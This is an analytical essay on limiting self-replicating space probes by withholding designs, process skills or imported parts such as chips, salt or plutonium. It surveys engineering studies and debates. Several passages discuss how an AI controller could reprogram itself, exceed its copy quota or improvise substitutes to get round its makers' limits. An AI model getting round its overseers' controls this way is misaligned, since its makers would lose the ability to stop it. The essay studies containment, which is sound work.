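# Withholding replication know-how from intelligent space probes

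## What does a probe need in order to build another probe?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that would build copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. No one has built one. Its appeal is that a society would pay to launch only one probe, or a handful, and the moons and asteroids of other stars would supply the material for the rest. If every probe made two more, the thirty-seventh generation alone would number over 100 billion, roughly one for each star in the Galaxy. This growth is also the reason for wanting a limit, because a probe that kept copying itself after its makers wanted it to stop would be light-years out of their reach, and its descendants would be even farther away.

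One way to limit a probe's replication is withholding, which means launching the probe without something it needs to copy itself: a design, a manufacturing skill, or a part it cannot make. This is hard when an AI, called the controller, runs the probe and decides what it builds, because a capable controller might work out or replace whatever its makers left out. Hardly anyone has written directly about withholding for probes, so the background comes from the mathematics of self-copying machines and from two engineering studies from around 1980, one of a starship and one of a lunar factory.

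### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to take machine reproduction seriously as a technical problem. According to an old objection, a machine needs a description of itself to copy itself, but that description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution was to use the same description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. His machine has a constructor (A), which builds whatever a description specifies, and a copier (B), which duplicates a description without acting on it. A control unit (C) runs the other two in the right order. The machine also carries a stored description of all three, written d(A+B+C).

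1. C sets A to work on the description. A reads it as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and control unit, with an empty memory.
2. C sets B to work on the same description. B copies it, and the copy goes into the empty memory.
3. C switches the new machine on.

The description covers A, B and C but not itself. B can copy it without interpreting it, so the description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would in turn need to contain another, and so on without end. *Theoretical Background*, the chapter of a NASA study that reviews this work, notes that living cells follow the same order, first reading their DNA to make proteins and then copying it for their offspring.

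Von Neumann proved the scheme for an abstract world, a checkerboard on which every square is in one of 29 states and changes state according to its neighbours. The machine is a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of coded instructions 150,000 squares long, nearly five times as many squares as the box contains. He also sketched a more physical version, in which a machine afloat in a sea of spare parts picks up a part, checks it against its instruction tape, and either fits it or throws it back. He never finished designing this version, which might have needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book-length survey of the field.

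The second step matters to anyone who wants a limit, because if the parent skips it, the offspring is a complete machine with an empty memory, able to work but not to reproduce. A replicator, in the strict sense, is a machine that can build a working copy of itself, *including the copy's ability to build further copies*. *Theoretical Background* likewise distinguishes a general-purpose constructor that builds any number of "sterile" machines from one that makes a duplicate that also holds the program for making duplicates, at which point the process can become "explosive". A parent with sterile offspring adds machines only at a steady rate, because none of its offspring build more.

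### Closure, and the parts that come from home

Whether a machine can replicate depends on what its surroundings supply. Von Neumann's floating machine is supplied with ready-made parts, which leaves out most of the engineering. The NASA team took this to an absurd extreme with a robot that "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot.

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of parts, materials and information that a replicator can supply for itself. The term owes much to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study. The study team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon that would grow into a self-copying factory. They treated closure as the question of whether such a system could provide itself with every material, part and assembly technique that its operations require.

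Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, break the question into several kinds of closure. Parts closure means the factory can make every one of its own parts. Matter closure means it can process the materials it needs, energy closure means it can generate the power, and information closure means it can direct all the work by itself. A factory that can make every kind of part has qualitative closure, but it may still lack quantitative closure if it can't make enough of them, or throughput closure if it can't make them fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper on lunar replication, adds that the factory must also make all the tools that make the components.

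That demand makes closure a lot of work to reach. If the factory can't make some part, the designer adds a machine to make it, but the factory may not be able to make all of that machine's parts either. The NASA team expected to repeat this process many times. Removing one machine from a closed system can also open several gaps, because other machines depended on what it produced.

Freitas and Merkle offer two examples to show that full closure is possible. For parts and materials, they cite the industry of the United States, whose factories, taken together, evidently produce more factories. For information, they cite computer viruses, which copy themselves with no human direction. The first example is convincing evidence that closure is possible, but it gives little indication of how small a closed system could be, since a national economy is much larger than a spacecraft. The second seems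 weaker because a virus needs a computer that is already built and running, much as the fuse-inserting robot needs a twin that is already built.

Full closure may not be worth having, either. The same survey cites studies of space manufacturing systems that were not meant to replicate, which put attainable closure at 90 to 96 percent by materials. The remaining 4 to 10 percent would come from home. The engineering literature calls these imported parts "vitamins", after the vitamin C that humans must eat because, unlike most vertebrates, they cannot make it. Microchips head most lists because producing a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment, so it is cheaper to ship the chips. Ball bearings and precision instruments are other candidates. Freitas and Merkle add that this argument holds for large machines. A factory that assembled things atom by atom, if anyone could build one, would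 be far lighter relative to its products, so there would be little reason to import chips.

Freitas and Merkle discuss imported parts as a way to save weight and cost, but depending on them can also limit replication. A probe with 96 percent closure stops copying itself when the imported 4 percent runs out. Its designers could impose this limit deliberately, for instance by making the probe rely on plutonium from home for heat and giving it no instructions for producing more.

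### A worked example

The most detailed plan for a self-copying starship is *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980). Robert Freitas, who also co-edited the NASA volume, enlarged the design of Daedalus so that it could stop and reproduce. Daedalus was an uncrewed fusion-powered craft that the British Interplanetary Society had planned for a one-way flight past Barnard's star. Fully fuelled, Freitas's probe has a mass of about 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, and carries a 443-tonne seed that does the reproducing.

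The seed lands on a small moon of a giant planet and spends 500 years building more machinery like its own, until it has become a factory about 780 times its original mass. Over the next 500 years, the factory builds one new probe with a new seed on board. The work takes thirteen kinds of robot. Some float in the planet's atmosphere to collect fuel, others dig ore (the factory has to process almost four tonnes of it every second), and others refine, fabricate, assemble, haul, inspect and repair. Building the factory first is faster because growth compounds. Freitas calculates that the job would take 390,000 years if the seed started on the new probe immediately, using the machines it had brought.

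This plan keeps von Neumann's stored description in six "memory caches". Each holds a complete read-only description of the starship, the seed and the factory, and instructions for building them. Three stay near the factory, where the computers compare them and go with the majority if one is damaged. Robots bury the other three in rock on the far side of the moon in case of disaster. Each cache also contains directions for copying a cache onto a blank one, which is von Neumann's second step, rather than a description of its own contents. Freitas puts the contents of a cache at about 9 trillion bits, a little over a terabyte. In 1980 he had to allow 54 tonnes for six caches, but today that much data fits on an ordinary disk drive. Leaving designs out of a probe would therefore save almost no weight, and the reason for doing it would be to limit the probe.

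Electronics are the hardest part to make here too. Freitas assumes that his robots can make ordinary parts about 1,600 times faster, for their weight, than they can make microchips. Enough chip-making robots to keep the factory on schedule would have weighed more than the entire seed. He therefore lets some of the fabricating robots multiply for 267 years and then rebuilds them as chip-makers. The probe imports nothing, but it has to wait to reach closure in electronics.

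Freitas's design is better evidence about what kinds of things a replicating probe must carry than about how much those things would weigh. He calls it a demonstration of plausibility, not a set of blueprints. He estimated the materials for the seed from the yearly consumption of American industry, and several of the rates assume a tenfold improvement on the technology of his day.

### Why anyone would want a limit

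The rate of one probe every 500 years is a choice and could easily be different. Freitas calculates that if the seed keeps growing for a second 500 years before it builds starships, the larger factory then produces three of them every two years. After a third 500 years of growth, it would use up the whole moon in 33 years. The probe doesn't have to carry anything extra for this; the only requirement is a decision to delay building starships.

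People have worried about runaway copying since self-replicating interstellar probes were first proposed. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea in the scientific literature to Michael Arbib in 1974, and Arbib was already asking what would happen if the machines began to mutate. The worry became a public dispute when the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilization would build such probes, that they would have reached every star by now, and that since we see none, no such civilizations exist. The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983. Wiley (2011) recounts the exchange in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* and sides with Tipler.

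Sagan and Newman argued that a prudent civilization would never build replicators. They warned that a mutation might leave the probes able and inclined to destroy the world that launched them, or to exceed any limit on their numbers until they had turned the Galaxy's matter into more probes. Tipler had already addressed this objection in the paper they were criticizing. He acknowledged the danger but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions so basic that a mutated copy would never start up.

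Wiley supports this by comparing probe replication with cell division. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop cancer. If engineers do no better than biology, the risk of a runaway probe anywhere in the Galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. This estimate assumes that building a starship over a thousand years is about as error-prone as one cell division. That seems fair for the stored description, perhaps even pessimistic given the voting among the caches, but it is a guess for the hardware.

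It also covers only accidents. Wiley's other argument is that a probe from an advanced civilization would be at least as intelligent as a human being and would notice when one of its offspring was dangerously abnormal. He proposes that if we cannot imagine the runaway scenario happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the Galaxy, we should not imagine it happening to the probes. But a group of brilliant humans who reached an empty planetary system might well decide to have many children. An intelligent probe would be better at guarding against copying errors, but it could also choose to exceed its quota. The NASA team had recognized this problem. Freitas and Gilbreath report that a machine that can reproduce in unfamiliar surroundings can probably also reprogram itself to some degree, and so might "program around" its makers' rules.

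Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that the dispute ended without a clear winner. Sagan and Newman would not build the machine, while Tipler would build it complete and restrain it. Both positions leave out a third option, which is to build it incomplete.

### What to leave out

Suppose the makers of Freitas's probe want it to explore, mine and repair itself, but never to produce a second probe. They could leave out a design, meaning a description of a machine's parts and how they fit together. The obvious design to omit is the seed's. If it were missing from all six caches, the factory could still build a starship, but the starship would reach the next star without a seed. However, Freitas has the seed and factory share the same standard modules, so the factory's plans reveal most of the seed's design. The controller might recover the rest by self-inspection,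 that is, by examining the probe's own structure.

A probe's makers could instead withhold a process skill, the ability to carry out a manufacturing step reliably, including whatever can be learned only by practice. Some of the robots in Freitas's factory grow ultrapure crystals and add traces of other elements to make material for chips. A controller with a perfect drawing of a chip could still ruin every crystal if it lacked this skill. Freitas does not separate skill from design. His caches carry "instructions and algorithms" for everything, which seems to assume that a long enough text could convey any skill.

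The last candidate is a part. The makers could supply finished chips but no means of producing more. The controller may understand chips as well as anyone, but it lacks the equipment to make them and the equipment to make that equipment.

Withholding differs from goal-based limits and hardware checks. A goal-based limit holds because keeping it is one of the controller's goals. The NASA team doubted that rules alone could bind such a machine, so it suggested teaching the machine right and wrong, and thought it might follow a moral standard more faithfully than people do. A hardware check is a device that blocks copying regardless of the controller's goals. The team's proposals included a cutoff after a set number of copies and a radio signal from Earth that would cut a factory's main power. The team put the cutoff in the machine's stored instructions, so if the controller can edit those,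 the cutoff works only as long as the controller leaves it alone. A locked file of plans aboard the probe is also a hardware check, because the probe has the plans and only the lock keeps it from using them.

A probe that is unwilling to copy itself, or is blocked from doing so, already has the plans, machines and skill it needs. It could start building the same day it changed its mind or got past the block. A probe that lacks a necessary ability would first have to find, invent or improvise what is missing, even if it is willing and nothing stops it from trying. That could take anywhere from an afternoon to centuries of failed experiments, depending on what is missing and how capable the controller is.

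The NASA volume contains an early description of withholding, in a discussion of business. A firm that leased out self-copying factories would have trouble keeping track of the offspring, so Freitas and Gilbreath record the suggestion that it instead sell a "mule", a fast, fully automatic factory that lacks "some vital software element or process necessary for replication". They predict a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore the mules' ability to replicate, and they doubt that any government or company could hold the technology back for long. They had in mind customers on Earth, with rival suppliers close by. Around another star, the controller would have no one to buy a kit from, but it could try to make its own, with a factory, a large supply of ore, and as much time as it chose to take.

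## How would a part the probe cannot make limit the number of copies?

If a probe needs imported parts that its controller can neither make nor do without, it has to stop copying itself when they run out, whatever its controller's goals. The number of imported parts therefore limits the number of copies.

### A probe that brings its own electronics

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a probe with such a limit, although they weren't trying to restrain it. They estimated that a small spacecraft could copy about 70 percent of itself by mass with current or nearly current technology.

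The probe weighs less than 100 kg and uses a robotic arm to collect material from asteroids. Metallic asteroids supply metal powder, carbon-rich ones supply an organic binder, and a printer squeezes out a mixture of the two called metal clay. Heat then burns off the binder and fuses the metal, and the same arm assembles the finished pieces. The probe makes 47 kg of each copy, mostly the printer, the mining equipment and structural parts. The other 23 kg come from Earth: computers, chips, sensors, radios, wiring, and solar cells packed in rolls. Any lasers and optics would also come from Earth.

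Borgue and Hein split the parts this way for practical reasons, not for safety. The machines that print solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kg each, and a self-copying probe would have to copy those machines too. In future work, they plan to close the gaps left by the imported parts on the way to full replication. They also judged the AI of 2020 too immature to run a large replicating factory and left some of the navigation to controllers on Earth, so they had no reason to ask what an intelligent machine might do when its supply of chips ran out. They do acknowledge that relying on imported parts limits the number of copies.

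Limiting copies by shipping parts from home can remove most of the saving that makes replication attractive. In Borgue and Hein's cost comparison, an ordinary probe with the same instruments and no copying equipment would weigh 25 kg. The imported parts for one copy weigh 23 kg, so building the copy in space saves launching only 2 kg. Borgue and Hein estimate that their probe becomes cheaper to launch than a fleet of ordinary ones after about 17 replications. The masses in their breakdown suggest about 23, because the first probe weighs 45 kg more than an ordinary one and each copy saves 2 kg. If the probe could make 90 percent of its mass, they put the break-even point at four replications.

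### Counting the kits

If the original probe leaves home with S spare kits, each containing the full set of imported parts for one probe, its lineage can include at most S further probes. Each new probe uses one kit, and although a parent can pass spare kits on to its offspring, no probe can add to the total. If R kits go to repairs, at most S − R remain for copies.

Ten kits allow ten copies in total, however the lineage branches. The original could build all ten itself, build one and send the other nine kits with it, or build several and split the remaining kits evenly among them so they can build more.

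The makers should plan for S copies rather than S − R, because a controller trying to make as many copies as possible could skip the repairs. It could also dismantle an old probe and put its electronics into a new one. That would raise the number of probes ever built, but the number in existence at any one time could not exceed S + 1.

A kit contains several kinds of part, and the scarcest kind sets the limit. If each probe needs n units of some part and the original carries s spare units, that part allows at most s/n copies. A probe with forty spare computers and ten spare rolls of solar cells can make ten copies. We therefore can't infer how tight the limit is from closure by mass. A probe that could make 99.9 percent of itself but lacked one indispensable sensor would face the same limit as Borgue and Hein's. A controller that learned to make computers would not raise the limit until it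 had also dealt with the shortage of solar cells.

*To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, by Ellery and Eiben, describes a replicator for the Moon that multiplies without such a limit. Every machine builds two more in each generation and stays in service, so the population triples each time. Tripling thirteen times gives about 1.6 million machines. Ellery and Eiben put the total at about 2 million because they add up the generations. The table compares this growth with that of the same machine limited to ten spare kits.

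| Generation | Machines, no limit | Machines, ten spare kits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 11 |
| 13 | 1,594,323 | 11 |

The columns are identical for two generations. The stock has no effect on growth until it runs out, and then growth stops, so no one could tell a limited replicator from an unlimited one by watching the early generations. Even large stocks last for surprisingly few generations. A million kits would run out in the thirteenth generation if they were always where the machines needed them.

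With Borgue and Hein's masses, ten copies would require 230 kg of kits, a modest launch even with the 70 kg probe included. Their probe is confined to the Solar System, but sending one like it to each of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars would require about 2.3 trillion kg of kits. The first ship would have to carry all of them, because its descendants could not add any, and they would weigh more than 200 times as much as Freitas's fully fueled starship. Relying on a stock of heavy kits is therefore impractical for a plan to visit every star.

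Weight would no longer usefully limit the number of copies if the missing part were light. If the only thing a probe could not make were a chip weighing one milligram, enough chips for the entire Galaxy would weigh 100 tonnes, less than a quarter of the mass of Freitas's seed. This case is plausible, since Borgue and Hein note that the parts that are hardest to copy, such as microchips, also tend to be light. The makers would then set the limit by choosing how many chips to pack.

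### Spares that age

Choosing that number is hard because stored parts deteriorate. Writing about probes in general, the metallurgist Peter Marinko points out in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) that engineers have almost no experience with machines older than about 50 years, and that their best example, Voyager, keeps running by relying on backup systems and switching off instruments. Over much longer periods, radiation damages crystals, atoms migrate through solder joints and thin films, and tin and zinc grow metal whiskers. All of these processes would affect a kit in storage.

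Suppose the makers want ten copies and expect half of the kits to fail in storage, so they pack twenty. If the kits last better than expected, the controller can make up to twenty copies. It might even help them last, for example by burying them in ice to shield them from radiation, a precaution that one of Marinko's readers suggests for whole probes. Each spare kit raises the possible number of copies further above the number the makers want, and the less they know about how the kits age, the more spares they have to pack.

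Marinko's other point favours the limit. He objects to dismissing the last few percent of a probe as minor, because they include the parts that are hardest to make. Besides chips and bearings, even the plastic coating on a wire depends on a petrochemical industry, which depends on carbon that living things concentrated over hundreds of millions of years. Marinko therefore doubts that self-replicating probes are possible at all, but his argument also suggests that a plain-looking part, if withheld, could be very hard for a probe to replace. However, his argument concerns present-day industry, and several of his readers replied that a civilization able to send such probes would have solved these problems or found ways round them.

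### Salt and metals on the Moon

Ellery and Eiben, unlike Borgue and Hein, designed their replicator to need outside supplies as a safeguard. It would use mostly lunar rock, but it would also need salt from Earth and tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material that a central facility would mine near the Moon's south pole. People could stop either supply, and Ellery and Eiben call each one a kill switch. They combine the two with other safeguards, such as codes that catch errors when a machine copies its instructions.

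Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, and the replicator needs them for its chemistry more than for its structure. Salt reacts with nitric acid to give hydrochloric acid, which breaks lunar minerals down into silica, clay and compounds of aluminium. Salt also reacts with calcium carbonate to give calcium chloride, and molten calcium chloride is the bath in which the replicator strips oxygen from metal ores. If the salt stopped coming, the replicator would lose a long list of products:

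- aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets, and the motors that need them
- transparent glass
- light detectors and piezoelectric sensors, which turn pressure into an electrical signal
- silicone plastics and oils
- drilling mud, and the binder that holds lunar soil together
- fresh electrodes and electrolyte for refining metal.

The four mined elements go into the replicator's machines. Tungsten hardens the steel for cutting tools, cobalt goes into the ferrite magnets of the motors, and selenium goes into the light detectors. Nickel makes up 80 percent of permalloy, a magnetic alloy, and a good part of kovar, an alloy that Ellery and Eiben use for wiring. The replicator would compute with vacuum tubes, which are far easier to make on the Moon than chips, and each tube needs a tungsten cathode, a nickel anode and grid, and kovar wires. Without the central mine, the replicator could not build new motors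 or computers.

Ellery and Eiben write that the loss of either supply would cripple the entire system. Machines that are already running might not be affected for a while. The chemical plant recycles much of its salt and acid, so an existing factory could presumably continue for some time with what it had, while a new factory would need a fresh load to start. This suits the aim of limiting numbers, since the shortage would prevent new factories from starting before it stopped existing ones.

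They also mention two difficulties. Cutting off salt would not work on Mars, where salts are common, so the missing material has to be scarce where the probes operate. And as the population grows, the supply hubs become traffic bottlenecks. This would hamper production, but it would also slow runaway growth, because a hub such as a mine can serve only so many machines.

### A fixed stock and a continuing supply

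A crate of chips and a regular shipment of salt both limit copying because the probe lacks a material it needs, but they give the makers different kinds of control. With a fixed stock, the makers set the maximum number of copies before launch. No one has to monitor the probe afterwards, and the limit would hold even if the civilization that sent it died out. But if the makers pack a thousand kits and regret it a year later, they can't take any back.

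A continuing supply of parts sets no fixed maximum on the number of copies. The machines can multiply for as long as shipments arrive, so the limit depends on someone at home being able and willing to stop sending them. The makers can start with a few machines, see how they behave, and then decide whether to send more parts. This suits the Moon, which is a few days' flight away and in plain view.

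This arrangement would work much less well at another star. A trip to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, would take 437 years at 1 percent of the speed of light, according to Centauri Dreams (2012), a website about interstellar flight. Radio news of a misbehaving probe would reach home in a little over four years. But if the senders had been launching one kit a year, 437 kits would already be on their way when they decided to stop. Unless they could order those kits to turn aside, the last would arrive more than four centuries later.

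A more basic problem with the central mine is that the controller would run it. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects asteroids around other stars to be much like the Sun's, partly because the remains of planetary bodies that have fallen onto nearby white dwarfs have a similar composition. If he is right, a probe's makers can't count on its destination lacking nickel or cobalt, so they would have to withhold something manufactured.

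Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, reviews the supply cut-offs and error-correcting codes he proposed with Eiben and states that "only the latter" would apply to an interstellar probe. He doesn't explain why there, but he describes the cut-offs as denying the machines centralized supplies, and a probe at another star has no central supplier. When he returns to the subject in 2025, he names two safeguards for probes, error correction and a cap on the number of generations.

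His objection is sound for salt and metals that someone has to keep sending or refusing. It doesn't apply to a stock that the makers pack before launch, because that stock needs no supplier, and distance only makes it harder to replenish. One of Marinko's readers describes a similar arrangement, in which a factory ship travels from star to star and builds probes that cannot replicate, until it wears out or uses up the components it can't make. Since its probes make no copies, the whole stock also stays aboard the ship. The reader argues that incomplete replication could still populate the Galaxy, though more slowly, and presents the shortage of components as a technical obstacle.

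### The plutonium proposal

Popular accounts of self-replicating probes also propose rationing the plutonium that would keep a probe warm between the stars. They don't credit anyone with this idea, and its origin is unclear. Neither Freitas's starship nor Borgue and Hein's probe uses this idea.

The fuel would presumably be plutonium-238, the isotope that powers the Voyager probes. It has the advantage that a probe could not simply dig it up. Discover's *More Plutonium, Please* mentions nuclear reactors in Idaho and Tennessee that could make it. But half of any stock would decay in about 88 years, whether the probe used it or not.

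This is a problem for the original probe even before it makes a copy. At 1 percent of the speed of light, it would reach Alpha Centauri with about 3 percent of its initial heat output, so it would have to leave home with about 32 times as much plutonium as it needed on arrival. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip takes 44 years and about 70 percent of the heat remains, which is tolerable. But Freitas's factory then takes a thousand years to produce the first new starship, and in that time the heat output of the spare plutonium would fall to about 1/2,700 of what it was. On that schedule, the probe could make no copies, and it would go cold itself.

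So plutonium limits the time available for copying more than the number of copies. A controller could use the spare fuel only if it built quickly, while the fuel was still hot. The makers could choose a longer-lived isotope. Borgue and Hein list americium among the possible fuels, and americium-241 has a half-life of about 430 years. About a tenth of it would remain after a 437-year voyage and a thousand years of building, although it initially gives only about a fifth as much heat per gram as plutonium. Even so, the number of copies would depend on how fast the controller worked, which its makers could not be sure of.

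The proposal also relies as much on withheld knowledge as on a missing part. Borgue and Hein ruled out nuclear power for their probe because a tonne of asteroid contains at most about a third of a gram of radioactive material. Ellery, who has a larger machine in mind, argues that a probe could build a working reactor from the materials of a moon like ours. If so, the fuel supply restricts only a controller that doesn't know how to build such a reactor.

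Finally, the probe needs the plutonium for the journey, but near a star it can use sunlight, as Borgue and Hein's does. A controller with no plutonium left could still fill a planetary system with copies. The shortage would limit only how many copies could stay warm on the way to the next system.

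## Are there other ways to make the missing part, or to do without it?

A probe needs something to compute with, but that doesn't have to be a microchip. If the controller finds another way to do what a missing part does, the stock of imported parts no longer limits how many copies the probe can make.

A factory can build a copy only if it provides every function the copy needs, so the makers need to leave only one gap that the controller can't fill. However, the controller may have several ways to fill that gap, and only one has to work. Suppose a missing part has ten possible substitutes, each with an independent 20 percent chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so the limit has about an 89 percent chance of failing even though each substitute is unlikely to work. These numbers are only an illustration, since no one has estimated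 the odds for a real probe.

In practice, substitutes often depend on the same things, which helps the makers. Suppose all ten need fine insulated wire, there is an even chance that the controller can make it, and each substitute has a 40 percent chance of working if the wire is available. Each still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten fail rises from 11 percent, if they were independent, to just over 50 percent. If the ten always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 80 percent, the same as with only one substitute.

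The makers can also withhold more than one part. If the controller has an 89 percent chance of replacing each of ten missing parts, its chance of replacing all ten is about a third, again assuming the outcomes are independent.

### Computing without chips

Microchips are the obvious part to withhold, because most designs either import them or struggle to make them. The most developed proposal for doing without them is Ellery's lunar replicator, which would compute with vacuum tubes. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that no one could manufacture transistors on the Moon. The Moon has plenty of silicon, but according to Ellery's *Neural Computational Architectures from In-Situ Resources for Planetary Exploration* (2022), it lacks the chemical reagents for processing silicon and the dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon useful electrical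 properties. The reagents seem to be the greater obstacle, because his table of lunar elements includes phosphorus, a standard dopant, at 0.6 percent of one type of rock.

A vacuum tube can do a transistor's job. Inside an airless glass or ceramic envelope, a hot cathode gives off electrons and an anode attracts them. A small voltage on a grid between the two controls how many electrons reach the anode, so the tube can amplify a signal or switch it on and off.

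The drawback of vacuum tubes is their size. In *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Ellery points out that ENIAC, an American computer from the 1940s, had almost 17,500 tubes, weighed over 25 tonnes and drew 150 kilowatts. He compares a simple processor, with about 2,200 logic gates, to a modern computer, with about 500 million (a low figure today). Replacing every transistor in a modern computer with a tube is not feasible.

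He therefore proposes to print analogue neural networks. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and responds if the total passes a threshold. A circuit can do this directly, with resistors to set the weights, joined wires to add the currents, and an amplifier to apply the threshold. Magnetic core memory, which the Apollo spacecraft also used, would hold the instructions for printing each circuit. It is a mesh of wires threaded through tiny magnetic rings, each of which stores one bit in the direction of its magnetization. A 3D printer would read the memory and print a circuit for the task at hand.

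Ellery argues that this saves space because a neural network grows only with the logarithm of the complexity of its task. The theorem he cites seems to support a weaker claim. As he states it, a neural network can replace a circuit of logic gates with fewer layers, but it may need somewhat more neurons than the circuit had gates. He also cites a proof that nine neurons are enough, in principle, to compute anything that any computer can. Such proofs rely on storing the machine's whole memory in the digits of a neuron's output, with no limit on the number of digits. A real circuit is too noisy to hold more than a few digits, so a working machine would need far more than nine neurons.

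### What exists so far

The simplest hardware that Ellery reports is a two-neuron circuit with fixed weights, which steered a desktop robot along a curved course of posts. His group then built a slightly larger circuit that could be taught, with two inputs, two middle neurons and two output neurons. A separate circuit compared the outputs with the right answers and signalled the errors. A small rover carrying both circuits learned to turn away from obstacles within 9 cm, though a person had to adjust the weights by hand. The rover was meant to demonstrate computing without chips, but it still depended on them because its amplifiers contained transistors.

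Ellery also describes an attempt to design a learning network with vacuum tubes. In simulation, each sub-circuit worked but the assembled network failed to learn. He suspects that the pairs of tubes serving as adjustable resistors caused the failure. Larger networks exist only as software. One, with five inputs and twelve neurons, guided a simulated rover through a field of rocks to three test goals.

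By 2022 Ellery had printed one of his replicator's two main components, an electric motor, except for its coils. He had not yet printed the other, a vacuum tube. His work makes a reasonable case that there is an alternative to chips and identifies the materials for it, but it doesn't yet show that a machine could build a useful computer from lunar rock.

### Would a copy with a weaker computer count?

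The loss of computing power would be enormous. Ellery suggests the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, as a possible minimum for adaptive behaviour. He also mentions GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights. If a printed circuit needed one gram of material per weight, a network of that size would have a mass of 175,000 tonnes, about half that of Freitas's full-grown factory. One gram may be too low, since ENIAC averaged about 240 grams per component.

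Memory would be a problem as well. Freitas's description of his starship, seed and factory takes up 9 trillion bits, so core memory would need 9 trillion rings, one for each bit. At a tenth of a milligram each, they would weigh 900 tonnes, twice as much as the seed. Marks etched into metal or glass might work better, since the description never has to change. A factory on a moon could perhaps house a huge, slow computer, but a seed could not carry one to another star.

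A copy that is less intelligent than its parent still counts as a replicator, provided it can run a mine, a chemical plant and a factory well enough to produce another machine with the same kind of computer as its own. The loss of intelligence then happens only once, because every later generation copies the weaker computer. Ellery and Eiben note that some writers reserve "self-replication" for exact copying and call the inexact kind "self-reproduction", but the distinction matters little when the aim is to limit the number of machines.

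How much intelligence the work requires is an open question. Ellery believes that a self-replicating probe needs a sufficiently capable AI to function. Small neural circuits might run individual machines, but the probe would also have to cope with unfamiliar ores and failing furnaces. The circuits would also need fine-tuning after manufacture, because analogue components vary. Ellery and Eiben call this need for fine-tuning a quandary, because they want the weights fixed so that the machines can't learn anything their makers don't know about.

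The original controller could run its copies remotely. A single imported computer might direct thousands of simple machines by radio, and those machines could keep multiplying without any new controllers. Ellery and Eiben propose that replicators should be able to receive messages but not send them, so that they can't share computing power. A controller that can make vacuum tubes could probably undo this restriction, because tubes also work in radio transmitters. Distance is a better safeguard, because a machine at Alpha Centauri would wait more than eight years for an answer from a controller in the Solar System. The copies might therefore fill one planetary system, but any that left for another star would have to operate without the controller's help.

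### The last few percent

Marinko's point about the last few percent of closure is the best reason to doubt that the controller will find substitutes. He applies it to furnace linings as well as to chips, bearings and insulation. A lining has to withstand the heat of a furnace, and making one requires a furnace. Asteroids also lack the water, air and gravity that people on Earth use to concentrate ore. He thinks no one has worked out an actual process plan for these steps.

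Marinko's readers proposed several substitutes, and he accepted some of them in *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026). For insulation, they suggested plastics made from carbon-rich meteorites, which contain 3 to 5 percent organic material. He agreed that carbon is common, but said a probe would still have to concentrate it. He had already considered glass and ceramics, which he finds brittle, heavy and hard to apply to fine wire. Ellery, however, includes both among the materials for his replicator, along with silicone. If a controller could work with bulky wiring, that wiring could probably be insulated somehow.

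Furnace linings are harder to avoid. Readers suggested melting metal with an induction coil while a magnetic field holds it away from any container. Marinko conceded that this would work for the nickel-iron found ready-made in some asteroids, although the coil would have to keep replacing the heat that the bare metal quickly lost. But most metal occurs as oxides, and stripping out the oxygen requires a hot, closed, chemically harsh vessel, which needs a lining. Pressing and heating metal powder avoids melting it but still requires lined furnaces. One reader passed on a chemist's estimate that suitable linings for space would take a decade or two to develop, which Marinko accepted as fair. A probe with centuries to spare would have time to develop them, if its controller is as capable as the chemists.

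Marinko also doubts that a factory in weak gravity could make steel clean enough for bearings. Molten rock and metal may solidify together, and a speck of oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across can start a crack. One reader suggested spinning the factory to create artificial gravity. Neither Marinko nor his readers had a ready substitute for chips. He is now designing a probe on paper to find out exactly where replication breaks down, and he assumes that it brings its computer from home.

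Another reader suggested that a probe could start with crude tools and use them to make better ones, as people did on the way from stone to steel. The reader estimated that a factory growing 1 percent a day would double in 70 days. Marinko replied that people had a whole planet of concentrated ores, and that the doubling would still stop when the imported parts ran out. The point about imported parts is correct as long as the factory needs them, but the crude tools are meant to reduce that need.

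Marinko's argument gives more reason to doubt that anyone will build a replicator soon than to trust withholding. He considers a probe that has to build a specified machine, to fine tolerances, within decades. He grants that replication is easy for anything that can "pay in error and time", as living things do. A controller trying to get round a limit could also accept errors and delays. It might build a hundred bad computers and keep the one that worked. Marinko warns that anyone who relaxed the requirements far enough would have seeded a biosphere and could no longer predict what it would become. That would deter a careful engineer but might not deter the controller.

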